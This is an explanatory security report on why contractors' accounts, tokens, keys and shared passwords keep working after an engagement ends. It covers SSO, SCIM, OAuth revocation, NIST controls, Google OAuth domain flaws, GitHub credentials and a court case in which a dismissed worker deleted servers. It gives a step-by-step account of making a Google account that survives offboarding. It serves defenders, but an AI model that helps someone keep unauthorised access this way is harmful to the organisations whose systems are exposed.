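# Orphaned accounts and credentials that outlive a contractor's engagement

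## How access is granted and why a contract's end does not remove it

Organisations give outside workers access to their computer systems for the length of a job and have to remove it when the job ends. If they remove only part of it, orphaned accounts and leftover credentials remain. An orphaned account is one that still works after its user has left or its purpose has ended. A leftover credential is a password, token, key or grant that still works after its holder's engagement has ended. Employees leave both behind too, but the problem is harder with contractors. Contractors are people who work for an organisation without being its employees, including freelancers, agency staff, and the staff of vendors and consultancies.

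Suppose a freelance engineer spends six months at an AI developer writing the code that scores new models. On her last day, an administrator disables her account at the identity provider, the central service that checks who a user is and confirms it to other applications. She can no longer log in to the company's email, chat or wiki. But the administrator does not think of the token she created so that a script could download private models, or the SSH key (a cryptographic key for logging in to a remote machine) she put on a training server. Nobody changes the password her team shared for the data-labelling tool. The token, the key and the password all still work the next morning.

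### Accounts, permissions and credentials

An account is a record in a system that stands for a person, a team or a program. A permission is a rule about what that account may do, such as read a repository or start jobs on a cluster. A credential is what somebody presents to get in. *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023), the specification of a widely used login protocol, defines a credential as evidence of the right to use "an identity or other resources". Some credentials prove who the holder is, and the system then looks up what that person may do. A bearer credential lets whoever presents it use a resource, with no further check of identity.

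One account can have many credentials. The engineer's account on a code platform might have a password, two tokens and a key, and if an administrator revokes one token, the other credentials still work. Removing a permission limits what the account and its credentials can reach but doesn't disable them. Disabling the account should stop every credential that depends on it, if the system checks the account's status each time someone uses one. An administrator who says "We removed her access" could mean any of these actions.

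### Single sign-on

Single sign-on (SSO) lets a person log in to many applications through one identity provider. The application never checks the password itself. As NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the process, the application receives an assertion, which is a verifiable statement about the user, and acts on that. With OpenID Connect, a login to the company wiki goes roughly like this:

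1. The engineer opens the wiki. It has no session for her browser, so it sends the browser to the identity provider with a login request.
2. The identity provider authenticates her, for instance with a password and a code from her phone.
3. The identity provider issues an ID token, a signed assertion that names the issuer, the user, the intended application and an expiry time. In one common variant the browser carries only a short code, which the wiki exchanges for the token directly.
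4. The wiki checks the signature, the intended application and the expiry time.
5. The wiki finds its own account for her and opens its own session, usually by setting a cookie in her browser.

After that, the browser sends the cookie with each request, and the wiki need not consult the identity provider again until the session ends. The expiry time in the token limits only how long the application may accept the token as proof of a login. The sample token in the specification is valid for 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes, but Sakimura and colleagues note that this time has no bearing on the length of the session. Jones, in *Clarify meaning of exp claim in ID Token*, a proposal to the group that maintains the specification, reported that some people had confused the token's expiry with the session's.

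Disabling the engineer's central account therefore makes step 2 fail from then on, but a session the wiki opened that morning lasts until the wiki ends it.

Her account inside the wiki also persists. According to NIST's *Common Federation Requirements*, the application's account has "a separate life cycle" from the central one. An application may link more than one outside identity to the same account, and it may accept logins other than SSO. If the engineer once linked a personal login to her wiki account, she can still use it after the company login is blocked. NIST counts an application's account as disabled only when the user cannot get in with it at all, and as terminated only when the application has also removed the identifiers, login methods and personal data attached to it. An administrator at the identity provider cannot disable or terminate the account alone.

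### What a SCIM deactivation changes

SCIM is a standard for creating, changing and deactivating accounts in applications from an identity provider. It uses ordinary web requests, in which POST creates a user record, PUT replaces its attributes, PATCH changes some of them and DELETE removes it. *System for Cross-domain Identity Management* (RFC 7644; Hunt, Grizzle and colleagues, 2015) defines standard addresses for users, groups and descriptions of the service itself. It defines none for sessions, tokens or keys, but it allows extensions.

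Even after a DELETE request, the application may keep the record, as long as it answers later requests about that record with a "not found" error and leaves it out of search results. These conditions cover only the responses the identity provider gets through SCIM, not what somebody with a working token can do elsewhere in the application.

When someone leaves, most identity providers send a PATCH that sets the user's "active" attribute to false instead of sending a DELETE, according to *SCIM Deprovisioning Is a Promise Your App Probably Breaks* (2026), a post by WorkOS, which sells SSO and SCIM components to software makers. This is reasonable because the record stays available for audits and the person may come back. But if the application developers' code only updates the user record, open sessions continue, and refresh tokens, the longer-lived tokens an application uses to obtain new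 access tokens, keep working. API keys are a worse problem, according to WorkOS, because applications often store them with no link to the SCIM user.

Some applications also learn of the change late because they synchronise on a schedule. With an hourly schedule, a person dismissed at 9:02 can remain active for most of an hour. WorkOS has a product to sell and does not count the applications that change only the user record, so the "probably" in its title is a vendor's judgement. But the limit it describes follows from the standard, because a success response to a SCIM request confirms only that the application accepted a change to a record. A company has to read the application's documentation or test the application to find out whether the change also ended sessions and revoked keys.

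### What token revocation reaches

The OAuth protocol lets a user permit one application to act for them in another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, or RFC 7009 (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), added a way to cancel the resulting tokens. The application holding a token sends it back to the server that issued it. The server checks the application's own credentials where it has any, confirms that it issued the token to that application, and invalidates the token. This method is meant for events such as a logout or the removal of an app, and one of its stated aims is to prevent abuse of "abandoned tokens".

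The revocation procedure is poorly suited to a departing contractor because the request has to come from the application that holds the token. The company that wants the token revoked may have neither the token nor that application's credentials. If the application runs on the engineer's own laptop, the request has to come from her laptop. Lodderstedt and colleagues also note that the user can withdraw the whole grant and that the issuing server can invalidate tokens to counter a threat. Whether a client company's administrator can trigger either action depends on the product.

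Revocation can also be incomplete. The standard requires servers to support it for refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. Some access tokens contain all the information a service needs to validate them, so the service does not check with the issuer. Such a token works until it expires, even after it is revoked, unless the operator has built an extra channel between issuer and service. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest short lifetimes as one remedy.

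SCIM notifies an application that someone has left but does not cancel their tokens. OAuth revocation does that, but a departure does not trigger it automatically, so developers have to connect the two in each application.

### Four questions and the exposure window

Whether a particular credential outlives an engagement depends on the answers to four questions.

- Who owns it? The owner may be a person, a team, a program or a code repository. Disabling a person's account does nothing to a key that the system has attached to a repository.
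- When does it expire? Some credentials have an end date from the start. Others last until somebody deletes them.
- Who can see it? Everyone who has opened a shared password file or a notebook with a key in it may have a copy, whoever the official owner is.
- Which event ends it? Candidates include disabling the central account, removing the person from a project, changing a password and deleting a key. An event that ends one credential may leave its neighbour untouched.

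The engineer's download token belongs to her and is stored in a script. It works until it expires or until she or an administrator deletes it. Five people know the labelling tool's password, which has no individual owner or end date, so the only way to shut her out is to change it. An inventory that lists credentials by owner would include the token but miss the password, so whoever compiles it also needs to check separately who can see each secret.

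The exposure window puts a number on the result. It is the time between the end of an engagement and the moment a credential expires or somebody revokes it, whichever comes first:

exposure window = min(expiry, revocation) − end of engagement

Suppose a contractor's engagement ends on 30 June and their access token expires on 30 July. The window, meaning the time the token still works after the engagement ends, is 14 days if an administrator revokes the token on 14 July and 30 days if nobody does. If the token has no expiry date and nobody revokes it, the window stays open indefinitely. If the token expired before 30 June, subtracting the dates gives a negative number, which counts as zero.

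Each credential has its own window, and a person's total exposure lasts as long as the longest one. If an administrator revokes nine credentials on the last day but overlooks a tenth for a year, the exposure lasts a year, though only through that one credential. The revocation date is when the credential stops working everywhere, which may be later than when the administrator revokes it in the console. The window measures only how long the credential could have been used, not whether anyone used it or how much it gave access to.

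### Why contractors are harder than employees

Automated offboarding usually begins when someone records a departure in the human resources system, which prompts the identity provider to act. Many contractors have no record in that system because a manager or the purchasing department hired them. The agency that employs them may also know of a departure before its client does.

Responsibility for removing access is unclear even when the person leaving is an employee. TechTarget's *Residual access failures put data at risk*, by the security consultant Kevin Beaver, describes offboarding as split between HR, IT, security and legal staff, where IT does not always know a person's employment status and everyone expects someone else to act. Beaver writes from experience and offers no measurements. For a contractor, responsibility is also split between two organisations.

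End dates also slip. For example, a project due to finish in June runs into August, so a manager extends the contractor's account to the end of September to be safe, and the work stops on 10 August. There is no resignation or exit interview to prompt anyone to close the account early. If it closes on 30 September, the exposure window is 51 days, even though every automatic step worked as intended.

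The other difficulty is that contractors often use email addresses and accounts the company does not control. A company can close an employee's work email address, but contractors often receive invitations at a personal or agency address, which the company may not recognise in a list of users. Contractors also have their own accounts on code platforms and on model hubs, the sites where developers store and share models and datasets, and the company adds these accounts to its private projects. When the work ends, the company can remove the account from its projects, but it cannot disable the account or control the other credentials the contractor has created on the platform.

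### What NIST expects at termination

US federal agencies apply SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and many private companies borrow from it. Control PS-4 covers the end of an individual's employment. It requires the organisation to disable the person's system access within a set period and to revoke "any authenticators and credentials associated with the individual". These are separate requirements, so disabling the central account satisfies only the first. Another requires the organisation to keep its own access to the information and systems the person controlled, which is a practical reason not to delete an account in a hurry.

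PS-7 extends the duty to outside providers. The organisation must require them to report, within a set period, when any of their staff who hold the organisation's credentials leave or change jobs. This works well for an agency or a consultancy but badly for a lone freelancer, since the only person who could send the notice is the one who is leaving.

AC-2, on account management, requires organisations to tell account managers when a user leaves or an account is no longer needed, review accounts periodically, and align account management with the termination process. One optional enhancement automatically disables temporary accounts after a fixed time, which would give a contractor's account an end date by default. Another disables accounts that have expired, are no longer used or no longer belong to anyone, which is close to a definition of an orphaned account.

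None of these controls sets a deadline, because NIST leaves the time limit blank for each organisation to fill in. FedRAMP is the US government's approval programme for cloud services. Its *Personnel Security (PS)* reproduces the May 2026 text and adds no time limit to PS-4 or PS-7. An auditor working from these texts alone can hold a company only to the time limit it chose for itself. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* includes the enhancement on ownerless accounts in two sets of required controls, Classes C and D, but not in Class B.

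PS-4 only partly covers shared secrets, because a password that five people know is hard to call "associated" with any one of them. A separate item in AC-2 requires the organisation to have a process for changing a shared account's credentials whenever someone leaves the group. That rule applies to the engineer's labelling-tool password if someone kept a list of who knew it.

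## Application accounts and shared logins outside single sign-on

After disabling the engineer's central account, an administrator still has to find and close every application account and shared login that works without it.

### How an account escapes the identity provider

In the simplest case, the company never connected the application to SSO. The engineer logs in with an email address and a password that the application itself checks, so her login still works after an administrator disables her central account, until someone removes her in the application's own settings. Sometimes the company couldn't connect the application because it doesn't support SAML, an older standard that many business applications use for SSO. Yambari (2025) argues in *The Kill Switch Myth* that most software in most organisations is unconnected. He co-founded Zluri, which sells offboarding software, and gives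 no data for this claim, but the mechanism he describes follows from how SSO works.

Other applications stay unconnected because of price. Some software makers include SSO only in their more expensive plans, and customers call the surcharge the "SSO tax". If a design tool costs $10 per user a month, or $25 on the plan with SSO, a company with 40 users would pay an extra $7,200 a year to connect it. 1Password's *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025), a report from a company that sells password and access management, describes SSO as often prohibitively expensive for this reason. According to Yambari, some departments pick the cheaper plan to avoid the surcharge. Here too, the engineer's login to the tool still works after the company disables her central account. But the company knows it has the tool and can put it on a checklist. It also keeps paying for her seat until someone removes her, so anyone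 reviewing the bill may find an account that the checklist missed.

Teams also sign up for tools without going through IT. Zylo (2026), which sells software for managing subscriptions, found that business departments control 81% of what organisations spend on subscription software and IT departments 15%. ChatGPT was the application staff expensed most. If IT staff don't know a tool exists, nobody checks it for the engineer's account after disabling her central one. If she set up the team's workspace herself, she may be its only administrator, in which case her colleagues need her help to remove her. If the team signed up through a "Sign in with Google" button using their work accounts, disabling her work account blocks that way of logging in, even though IT never approved the tool.

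A contractor may also have joined an application as a guest, through an invitation sent to a personal or agency email address. She may have no central account, and if she has one, disabling it leaves the guest account active. 1Password lists guests among the users who can access applications without SSO. *Offboarding Under Pressure* (2026), from Valence Security, which sells security tools for online applications, includes personal email accounts among the things most organisations cannot see when someone leaves.

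Connecting an application to SSO doesn't always remove the old way of logging in. Valence Security names GitHub, NetSuite and Salesforce as applications that often allow local logins, which the application checks itself. People who had a password before the company introduced SSO may still have it, and companies sometimes keep one for a top-level administrator so that someone can get in if the identity provider fails. After the company disables the engineer's central account, she can't log in through SSO, but her local password still works. If she has forgotten it, she can reset it if the application sends the link to her agency address, but not if it sends the link to a work mailbox that the company has closed. An administrator can prevent this by requiring SSO for every user, but should check which users the application exempts.

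The last, narrower route exists when the company requires SSO without exceptions but has not set up SCIM, so the application is not notified that the engineer has left. She cannot log in again, but her account stays active with its old role and permissions. It becomes usable if someone later relaxes the SSO rule. If she returns a year later for a smaller job and gets the same central account back, she regains her old permissions in the application too. Setting up SCIM helps, but Mark Hillick, head of security at the financial company Brex, says in 1Password's report that its effectiveness varies between software makers. Yambari adds that many companies first test it during a real departure.

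### How many applications are outside single sign-on

Published counts of applications per organisation differ by a factor of eight, partly because the companies that publish them count different things. Okta's *Businesses at Work Infographic* (2025) gives an average of 101 per customer worldwide for 2024. Okta sells single sign-on and mostly sees the applications its customers have connected to it, so its count probably misses many others. Torii's *The SaaS Benchmark Annual Report 2026* (2026) gives an average of 831. Torii sells software that finds and manages subscriptions, and it classifies more than 61% of those applications as shadow IT, meaning software that staff use without the IT department's approval. CIO Dive reports an average of 2,191 for large enterprises from the same research.

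Torii's *Managing SaaS Sprawl* counts an application if somebody in the company pays for it, uses it or has an account in it, so a tool that one person tried once in 2023 is on the list. The resulting number overstates how much software a company relies on, but the method suits a search for orphaned accounts because it includes applications whose accounts nobody uses.

BetterCloud, a third seller of subscription management, surveyed 525 IT and security professionals for *The 2026 State of SaaS report* (2026). According to the report, 56% of applications in use have IT approval. Organisations run an average of 27 applications with AI features, about 22% of the total, which implies a total of around 120. In mid-sized organisations, the average number of applications rose from 116 to 164 in a year. Respondents presumably counted only the applications they knew about, which would explain why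 their totals are closer to Okta's than to Torii's.

The best current figure for the share of applications behind SSO comes from a 1Password survey of 5,200 desk workers in six countries. The IT and security professionals among them said that 66% of their applications were behind SSO on average. In North America, 1Password (2025) put the share outside SSO at 30%, slightly below the 34% worldwide. IT departments can only estimate the share for applications they know about, and 1Password notes that the figure leaves out unsanctioned ones. Bitwarden, which sells a password manager, reports that 89% of organisations use SSO and that 57% have up to 50 applications that do not support it. Because "up to 50" could mean three or 49, this is little help in estimating the size of the gap.

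Torii's and 1Password's figures can be combined to estimate roughly how many applications are outside SSO. Suppose IT departments know only about the 39% of applications that are not shadow IT, and that 66% of those are behind SSO. Then about 26% of all applications are behind SSO, or roughly 210 out of 831, and 620 are outside it. The two figures come from different organisations, and some unapproved applications do use a company's Google or Microsoft login, so the true share behind SSO could be a good deal higher. Yambari estimates that disabling SSO may remove 20–40% of an employee's access, which is consistent with this, but he doesn't say where his range comes from. All of these companies sell something that a customer with many unconnected applications might buy. No contractor has an account in all 831 applications, and an average doesn't show how many of the tools a particular contractor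 used were outside SSO, which is the number that matters when she leaves.

### A second Google account made from a work address

Many companies use Google Workspace, Google's paid email and office suite, as their identity provider. In December 2023 the security company Truffle Security showed that a worker could prepare a second Google account that would survive offboarding. The method, which Truffle Security's *Google OAuth is broken sort of* describes, needs no technical skill:

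1. While she still has her work email, the engineer signs up for a new Google account under a variant of her address, such as engineer+x@company.example. Google delivers mail for that variant to her ordinary inbox.
2. She opens the verification message there and confirms the address. She now has a personal Google account, with its own password, under an address that ends in the company's domain.
3. She uses it to sign in to Slack or Zoom. The application reads the domain at the end of the address and lets her into the company's workspace.
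4. The company disables her real account when she leaves. The second account keeps working, because it never belonged to the company's Google organisation and does not appear in the administrator's list of users.

Truffle Security reported this to Google on 4 August 2023, and Google paid a $1,337 reward in October. In November, Truffle Security privately warned dozens of application makers, including Slack and Zoom. It disclosed the issue publicly on 16 December, 134 days after the first report, and said Google had not yet made any change.

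Two of the affected companies confirmed the problem in their own products. Tailscale makes software that links a company's computers into a private network. Its security bulletin, *TS-2023-009* (2023), says that a dismissed employee could have stayed on that network with such an account. Tailscale blocked these accounts on 21 December, the day it learned of the finding. Nudge Security, which sells tools for discovering online applications, fixed its login, searched its customers' environments and found only known test accounts. Its updated post, *Google OAuth vulnerabilities explained* (2025), says that the problem is "happening today" but also that nobody has reported an exploit. The second statement is more specific and agrees with Nudge's own search, so although the method works, there is no public case of a former worker using it.

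### The domains of failed startups

In *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw* (January 2025), Truffle Security co-founder Dylan Ayrey reports a related finding about companies that close. He bought the domain of a defunct startup. A domain's new owner can open a Google Workspace and recreate the addresses of former staff. Ayrey could not read their old email, but he could sign in to their old accounts at ChatGPT, Slack, Notion, Zoom and several HR systems, which held tax documents and social security numbers. Some applications also showed new users the full user list, which supplied more addresses to recreate.

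He estimated that more than 10 million accounts were open to this. He searched the startup database Crunchbase, found over 100,000 domains of failed startups for sale, and assumed that each startup had ten employees and used ten applications. He reports testing one domain. The order of magnitude is therefore plausible for accounts that once existed, but nobody knows how many of them still hold data or would accept the login.

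The finding also matters when a contractor's firm closes, a case Ayrey does not discuss. Suppose a small agency closes and lets its domain lapse while two of its former staff still have guest accounts in a client's workspace. Whoever buys the domain can receive mail at their old addresses, including password reset links. This could put the client at risk even though it is still in business and its only mistake was leaving the two guest accounts open.

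### Whose fault it is, and what would fix it

When someone uses "Sign in with Google", Google sends the application facts about the user, called claims. Three of them matter here. The email claim is the user's address. The hd (hosted domain) claim is the domain of the Google organisation the account belongs to, and personal accounts don't have one. The sub claim is an identifier for the Google account itself, which Google says it never changes or reuses.

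Parad, who works for the login software vendor Authress, firmly answers no in *Are millions of accounts vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw?* and blames the applications. If somebody recreates an old address, Google gives the new account a new sub (user identifier), so an application that recognises users by sub would refuse it. Only applications that match people by email let the wrong person in, and they would also be open to a password reset through any other email provider. Google took the same position.

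Ayrey replied that sub is unreliable in practice. He quoted an unnamed engineer at a large technology company, who said that it changed in about 0.04% of Google logins, or hundreds of that company's users in a week. Google said it had seen no evidence of this. One unnamed engineer's figure is weak support, and a changed sub might also mean that someone had deleted a Google account and made a new one. On the evidence so far, Google and Parad have the stronger argument on this point.

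But `sub` does not solve everything, because many applications let anyone with an email address on the company's domain join the company's workspace without an invitation. The table shows what happens in these applications, depending on what each one checks.

| What the application checks | Can a second account made from a work address join? | Can a domain's new owner open an old user's account? | Can a domain's new owner join as a new user? |
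|---|---|---|---|
| email only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| email and hd | No | Yes | Yes |
| sub, and the domain in email | Yes | No | Yes |
| sub and hd | No | No | Yes |
| sub, and admits only people whom an administrator has invited | No | No | No |

Checking sub would not have kept the engineer out in 2023, because her second account has a valid sub of its own. Checking hd would have, because that account has no hd claim. An application cannot tell from either claim that a domain has changed hands, so the domain's buyer can still join as a new colleague and look around. Ayrey proposed that Google add a permanent identifier for each workspace, which would let applications detect the change. Parad calls the proposal naive, because an application that ignores sub could ignore a new claim too. The identifier would still help careful developers, who currently have no such claim to check.

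### What Google has changed since

Google has responded mostly by changing its advice to developers. In October 2024, two days after receiving Ayrey's report, it closed the report and said it would not fix the problem. It reopened the report on 19 December, ten days after a security conference accepted his talk on the subject, paid him another $1,337 and told him it was working on a fix. By 15 January 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Google OAuth Vulnerability* (2025), Google had added a warning to its documentation that developers should identify users by sub and never by email. The advice was not entirely new, because Truffle Security had found a warning against using email in Google's documentation in 2023.

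Google's current sign-in reference repeats the warning. It also tells developers to check hd, not the domain in the email address, if they want to admit only members of an organisation. It lists no workspace identifier like the one Ayrey proposed. In April 2026, *Supporting Google Account username change in your app* (Reimers, Steier and Strickland, 2026) gave developers another reason to use sub. Google had begun to let users in the United States change their Gmail address, and an application that matches people by email may fail to recognise them afterwards.

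Google gives administrators a tool that finds personal accounts made with company addresses and invites their owners to hand them over. Google's *Transfer unmanaged personal accounts* acknowledges that someone who leaves might keep using such an account to reach company resources. It also says that the tool handles only conflicts over an account's primary address, not over an alias. Google's *Prevent creation of unmanaged user accounts* offers two ways to stop people creating these accounts, one of which is to create a managed user for every person with an address on the domain. Creating managed users doesn't help against the plus-sign method, because the engineer already has a managed account and can invent as many variants of her address as she likes.

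The other option is to block Google's verification messages at the mail server, which should work if the company blocks all of them. But the filter Google suggests matches an English subject line, so it misses messages in other languages. Google's alternative lets current users, including the engineer before she leaves, receive the messages. Companies can also look for existing accounts. Nudge Security suggests searching the mail logs for Google verification messages sent to an address with a plus sign. Truffle Security advised turning off Google login in each application and requiring SAML, which not every application supports.

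### Shared logins

A shared login is an account whose credentials several people use. Some teams share a login to avoid paying for a separate seat for each user. Others share because a system comes with a single all-powerful account, such as a cloud provider's root account, and it would be dangerous for only one person to hold it. Wilson (2026), in *Twelve Quick Tips for Managing IT Disasters in Small Research Software Teams*, advises that at least two people have the credentials for the cloud root account, the domain registrar and the team's password manager. One of his examples of a disaster is a graduate student leaving when only she can log in to the service she set up.

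This is sensible advice, but it means that whenever one of those people leaves, a former colleague knows the root password. Wilson also tells teams to keep an offboarding checklist and revoke a leaver's digital access as soon as they can. For a root account, that has to include changing the password, because the person who left and the person who stayed log in as the same user and there is no separate access to revoke.

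The same holds for anything a person can remember or copy. Wilson recommends a team password manager, which is much better than sending passwords over chat. When an administrator removes the engineer from the shared vault, she stops receiving new and changed passwords, but any password she copied beforehand still works. If the vault records which entries she opened, the company can change those first, but it is safer to assume she knows everything she had permission to see.

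Shared second factors have the same weakness. Many accounts ask for a six-digit code from a phone app as well as a password. The app and the server both hold a secret called a seed, and each calculates the code from the seed and the current time, usually in steps of 30 seconds:

code = f(seed, ⌊time ÷ 30 s⌋)

The function that generates the login codes is public, so only the seed is secret. When a team shares an account, several people scan the same QR code, which contains the seed, or they keep the seed in a shared vault. Each of them can then calculate every future code offline, without leaving a trace on the server. If the company changes the password but keeps the seed, a departed contractor who has the seed needs only the new password to log in. The company therefore has to replace the seed too, along with any printed recovery codes.

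Team mailboxes need attention first because an address such as data-team@company.example often receives the password reset links for the team's other accounts. If the team shares the mailbox password and the company changes the other passwords first, a former member can request a reset and choose a new password for an account the company has just secured. The safe order is to change the mailbox password, end its open sessions, and then deal with the accounts that depend on it. Some email systems let colleagues open a team mailbox from their own accounts without a shared password, so removing a person's access is enough.

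### Why companies put off rotation, and why logs cannot name the user

Rotating the password is the only way to remove one person's access to a shared login without ending it for everyone. The remaining users then all need the new password, and any script or configuration file that contains the old one stops working. Often nobody has a list of these files. If the login runs a nightly job, the person who changes the password may not discover a forgotten copy until the next morning, after the job has failed. The risk of leaving the password unchanged is less visible, and a shared account has no single owner responsible for weighing that risk against the disruption of changing it.

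A team of 20 people who stay for a year on average has about 20 departures a year, so changing every shared password whenever someone leaves would mean a change every two and a half weeks. Many teams would prefer a fixed schedule. If passwords change every 90 days and departures are spread evenly, a leaver keeps a working password for 45 days on average and close to 90 at most. A quarterly schedule alone would also not meet NIST's control on shared accounts.

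Sharing an account also makes it harder to establish who used it. A login record typically contains the account name, the time and the network address of the connection. If five people use the account and a sixth who left in June still knows the password, those details may not show which of the six logged in. The login also gives no grounds for an alarm, because the account is authorised and the password is correct. Investigators have to identify the person from the network address or from evidence on somebody's computer. If each person has an individual account with the administrator permissions they need, the record identifies the person, and disabling that account ends their access without affecting anyone else.

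### Kandula Nagaraju and NCS

NCS, an IT services company in Singapore, dismissed Kandula Nagaraju for poor performance in October 2022, and his last day was 16 November. News reports describe him as an employee, but the access he kept would have worked the same way for a contractor. He felt "confused and upset" at his dismissal because he thought he had done good work, according to *Fired employee accessed company's computer test system and deleted servers*, a CNA news report based on court documents. He had been part of a 20-member team that ran a system for testing new software before launch.

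After NCS fired an IT worker, an administrator login to its test system still worked. Information Age's *Fired IT worker jailed for deleting servers*, which follows CNA's reporting, says that he used it six times in January 2023, once in February and 13 times in March. He had gone back to India, then returned to Singapore in February for a new job. In January and February he wrote scripts to test whether he could delete the servers, according to the CNA report quoted in Slashdot's *Fired Employee Accessed NCS' Computer 'Test System' and Deleted Servers*. On 18 and 19 March he ran a script that deleted about 180 virtual servers, one at a time.

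The NCS team noticed the next day, when it could not reach the system. It tried to repair the fault before discovering that the servers were gone. The company put its loss at S$918,000, about US$678,000. The servers held no sensitive information, according to the Indian newspaper Udayavani, and NCS described the test system as standalone. In June 2024 a court sentenced Kandula on one charge of unauthorised access to computer material and took a second charge into consideration. CNA reports a prison sentence of two years and eight months, while NDTV reports two years and six months. CNA's figure is probably right, because CNA drew on the court documents and Information Age reports the same figure.

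The exposure window for that login was at least 123 days, from Kandula's last day of work to the second day of deletions. NCS could have closed it on any of those days by changing one password or disabling one account. Its internal investigators later found several network addresses, which they gave to the police when the company reported the case on 11 April. A network address identifies an internet connection, which may belong to someone other than the person who logged in. When Kandula logged in on 23 February, he was renting a room with a former NCS colleague and using that colleague's Wi-Fi.

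## Access tokens and keys on code-hosting platforms

A nightly script cannot type a password or approve a prompt on a phone, so the engineer who writes it gives it a token or a key. Many of these credentials give access to code-hosting platforms, where companies keep their source code and run the jobs that test and release it. GitHub is the most widely used, and its documentation explains who owns each credential and who can revoke it.

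GitHub stores code in repositories. A company groups its repositories in an organisation, and a large company may group several organisations in an enterprise. Most people join with their personal account, but a company can instead create accounts through its identity provider. GitHub calls the holders of these accounts Enterprise Managed Users. The freelance engineer would normally use her own account, either as a member of the organisation or as an outside collaborator, who can access only particular repositories.

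### Who owns each credential

The table is based on GitHub's reference on credential types and its newer guide to revoking them. It covers the everyday controls but omits the bulk controls GitHub added in 2026.

| Credential | Lifespan | Owner | Who can see it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | No set end | User | The user; organisation owners see only its SSO authorisation | The user; owners can withdraw the SSO authorisation |
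| Fine-grained personal access token | Up to a year, or no expiry | User | The user and organisation owners | The user; owners can withdraw its access to the organisation |
| OAuth app token | No set end | User | The user, as an authorised app | The user; owners can bar the app |
| GitHub App user token | 8 hours by default; its refresh token lasts 6 months | User | The user, as an authorised app | The user; owners can suspend or uninstall the app |
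| User SSH key | No set end | User | The user; owners see only its SSO authorisation | The user; owners can withdraw the SSO authorisation |
| Deploy key | No expiry date | Repository | Repository administrators | Repository administrators; organisation owners can disable all deploy keys at once |

A personal access token is a string that a user creates to give scripts some or all of her permissions. GitHub issues an OAuth app token when a user allows another application to act for her. A GitHub App is a program registered on GitHub that can act for a user or under its own identity. A user with an SSH key uploads the public half to GitHub and keeps the private half on her laptop. She may use the same key to log in to servers.

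Organisation owners cannot list classic tokens because these tokens are not tied to any one organisation. The engineer gives a classic token broad permissions, such as reading and writing repositories, and it works wherever her account has those permissions. The same token might download one client's evaluation code, push changes for another client and update her personal website. When she creates a fine-grained token, however, she has to name a "resource owner". If she names the client's organisation, its owners can see the token and revoke it.

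When a client revokes an engineer's fine-grained token, GitHub keeps the token but changes its resource owner from the organisation to the engineer. If she is still a member of the organisation, she can change the owner back and use the token there again, although the organisation may require approval for that. Any SSH keys that she created with the token keep working after the revocation.

The one way to revoke somebody else's classic token completely is to submit the token string to GitHub's revocation service, which anyone with the string can do without logging in. If the engineer left her token in a deployment script on the client's server, the client can copy it from there and submit it. The client cannot do this for a token that exists only on her laptop, because it never sees the string. The service also accepts fine-grained tokens and the tokens of OAuth apps and GitHub Apps, but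 not SSH keys.

According to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, GitHub automatically cancels personal access tokens and OAuth tokens that nobody has used for a year, as well as tokens that someone publishes in a public repository. It also deletes user SSH keys after a year without use. But if the engineer's token is in a script that runs every night, it never reaches the one-year limit, so a copy on her laptop keeps working as long as the script keeps running.

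### Withdrawing an authorisation and deleting a token

When an organisation uses SSO, an engineer must log in through the identity provider and authorise a classic token or SSH key before it can reach the organisation's resources. An administrator can later withdraw that authorisation, which stops the token from working for that organisation but not elsewhere. Deleting the token disables it everywhere.

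When a contractor uses a personal account, the right remedy is usually to withdraw her token's authorisation for the client's organisation. The client has no claim on a token that she also uses for another client, and GitHub lets companies delete users' credentials only on managed accounts. She cannot reauthorise the same token for that organisation, and authorising a new one would require a working company login, which she no longer has.

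However, the method does not affect a credential that never had an authorisation. The token also keeps its access to any organisation in the same enterprise that does not enforce SSO, along with any enterprise-level permissions. If the engineer approves an OAuth app while she has an active SSO session, GitHub authorises the app's token automatically. Neither she nor an administrator can see that authorisation in GitHub's interface, and the API that lists authorisations omits it too, so an administrator could clear every listed authorisation and still miss one of these tokens.

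### Disabling the identity provider account

An organisation needs GitHub's Enterprise Cloud plan to use SSO. On a cheaper plan, GitHub has no connection to the identity provider, so disabling the engineer's central account doesn't affect her GitHub access, and an owner has to remove her by hand.

If the organisation uses SSO without SCIM, the contractor can't log in after her session expires, but she remains a member of the organisation, as in other applications set up this way. Her authorised tokens also still work, according to GitHub's *About SCIM for organizations*, so her scripts can still download the code. Deploy keys still work too, because they don't depend on her login.

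An Okta customer, User16952936220821148929 (2023), described in the support forum post *Github Organisation* a company that used Okta for logins to GitHub but had not set up SCIM, partly because its developers linked their own GitHub accounts. When someone left and the company removed their Okta account, their tokens and SSH keys stayed active. The customer tested one account in a new organisation and found that its token still gave access. An Okta employee replied that this was "not the expected behaviour", then suggested that the missing SCIM connection might be the cause.

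The second part of that reply was right. The first part contradicts GitHub's documentation, which describes this same outcome for an organisation without SCIM. One test on one account would be weak evidence by itself, but its result matches the documentation. Neither the test nor the documentation shows how many organisations have the same set-up.

SCIM removes a person from the organisation when the identity provider reports a departure, but it can fail in two ways that matter for contractors. If a manager invites a contractor directly on GitHub instead of through the identity provider, GitHub may not link her account to a SCIM record, and SCIM may not remove her when she leaves. SCIM also depends on the authorisation of the GitHub user who approved the connection, and it stops working for everybody if that user leaves the organisation. If a contractor set up the connection, her departure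 could therefore break automatic removal for everyone who leaves after her. GitHub recommends creating a separate account to approve the connection.

### Removing the person from the organisation

According to GitHub's *How should I offboard users?*, removing a person from the enterprise stops their tokens, SSH keys and app authorisations from reaching the company's private resources. Disabling the central account does not. After removal, the credentials still exist and work for the person's other projects.

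If the company adds the engineer back, her old credentials regain their access. A token she left on a borrowed machine works again from her first day back, unless GitHub has cancelled it for lack of use. The company can reduce this risk by revoking the SSO authorisations before it removes her, so she has to create new tokens if she returns.

Removing outside collaborators takes more work because an administrator cannot do it through the enterprise settings and has to remove them from each repository. If an engineer had access to 12 repositories and the administrator removes her from only 11, her token still gives access to the twelfth.

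GitHub says that some large companies have relied on removing a leaver from every organisation in their enterprise, which is often not enough. The person may remain in the enterprise with an administrative role or a licence for Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. If an administrator removes them from only one of several organisations, they keep access to any repository in that organisation that is open to the whole enterprise.

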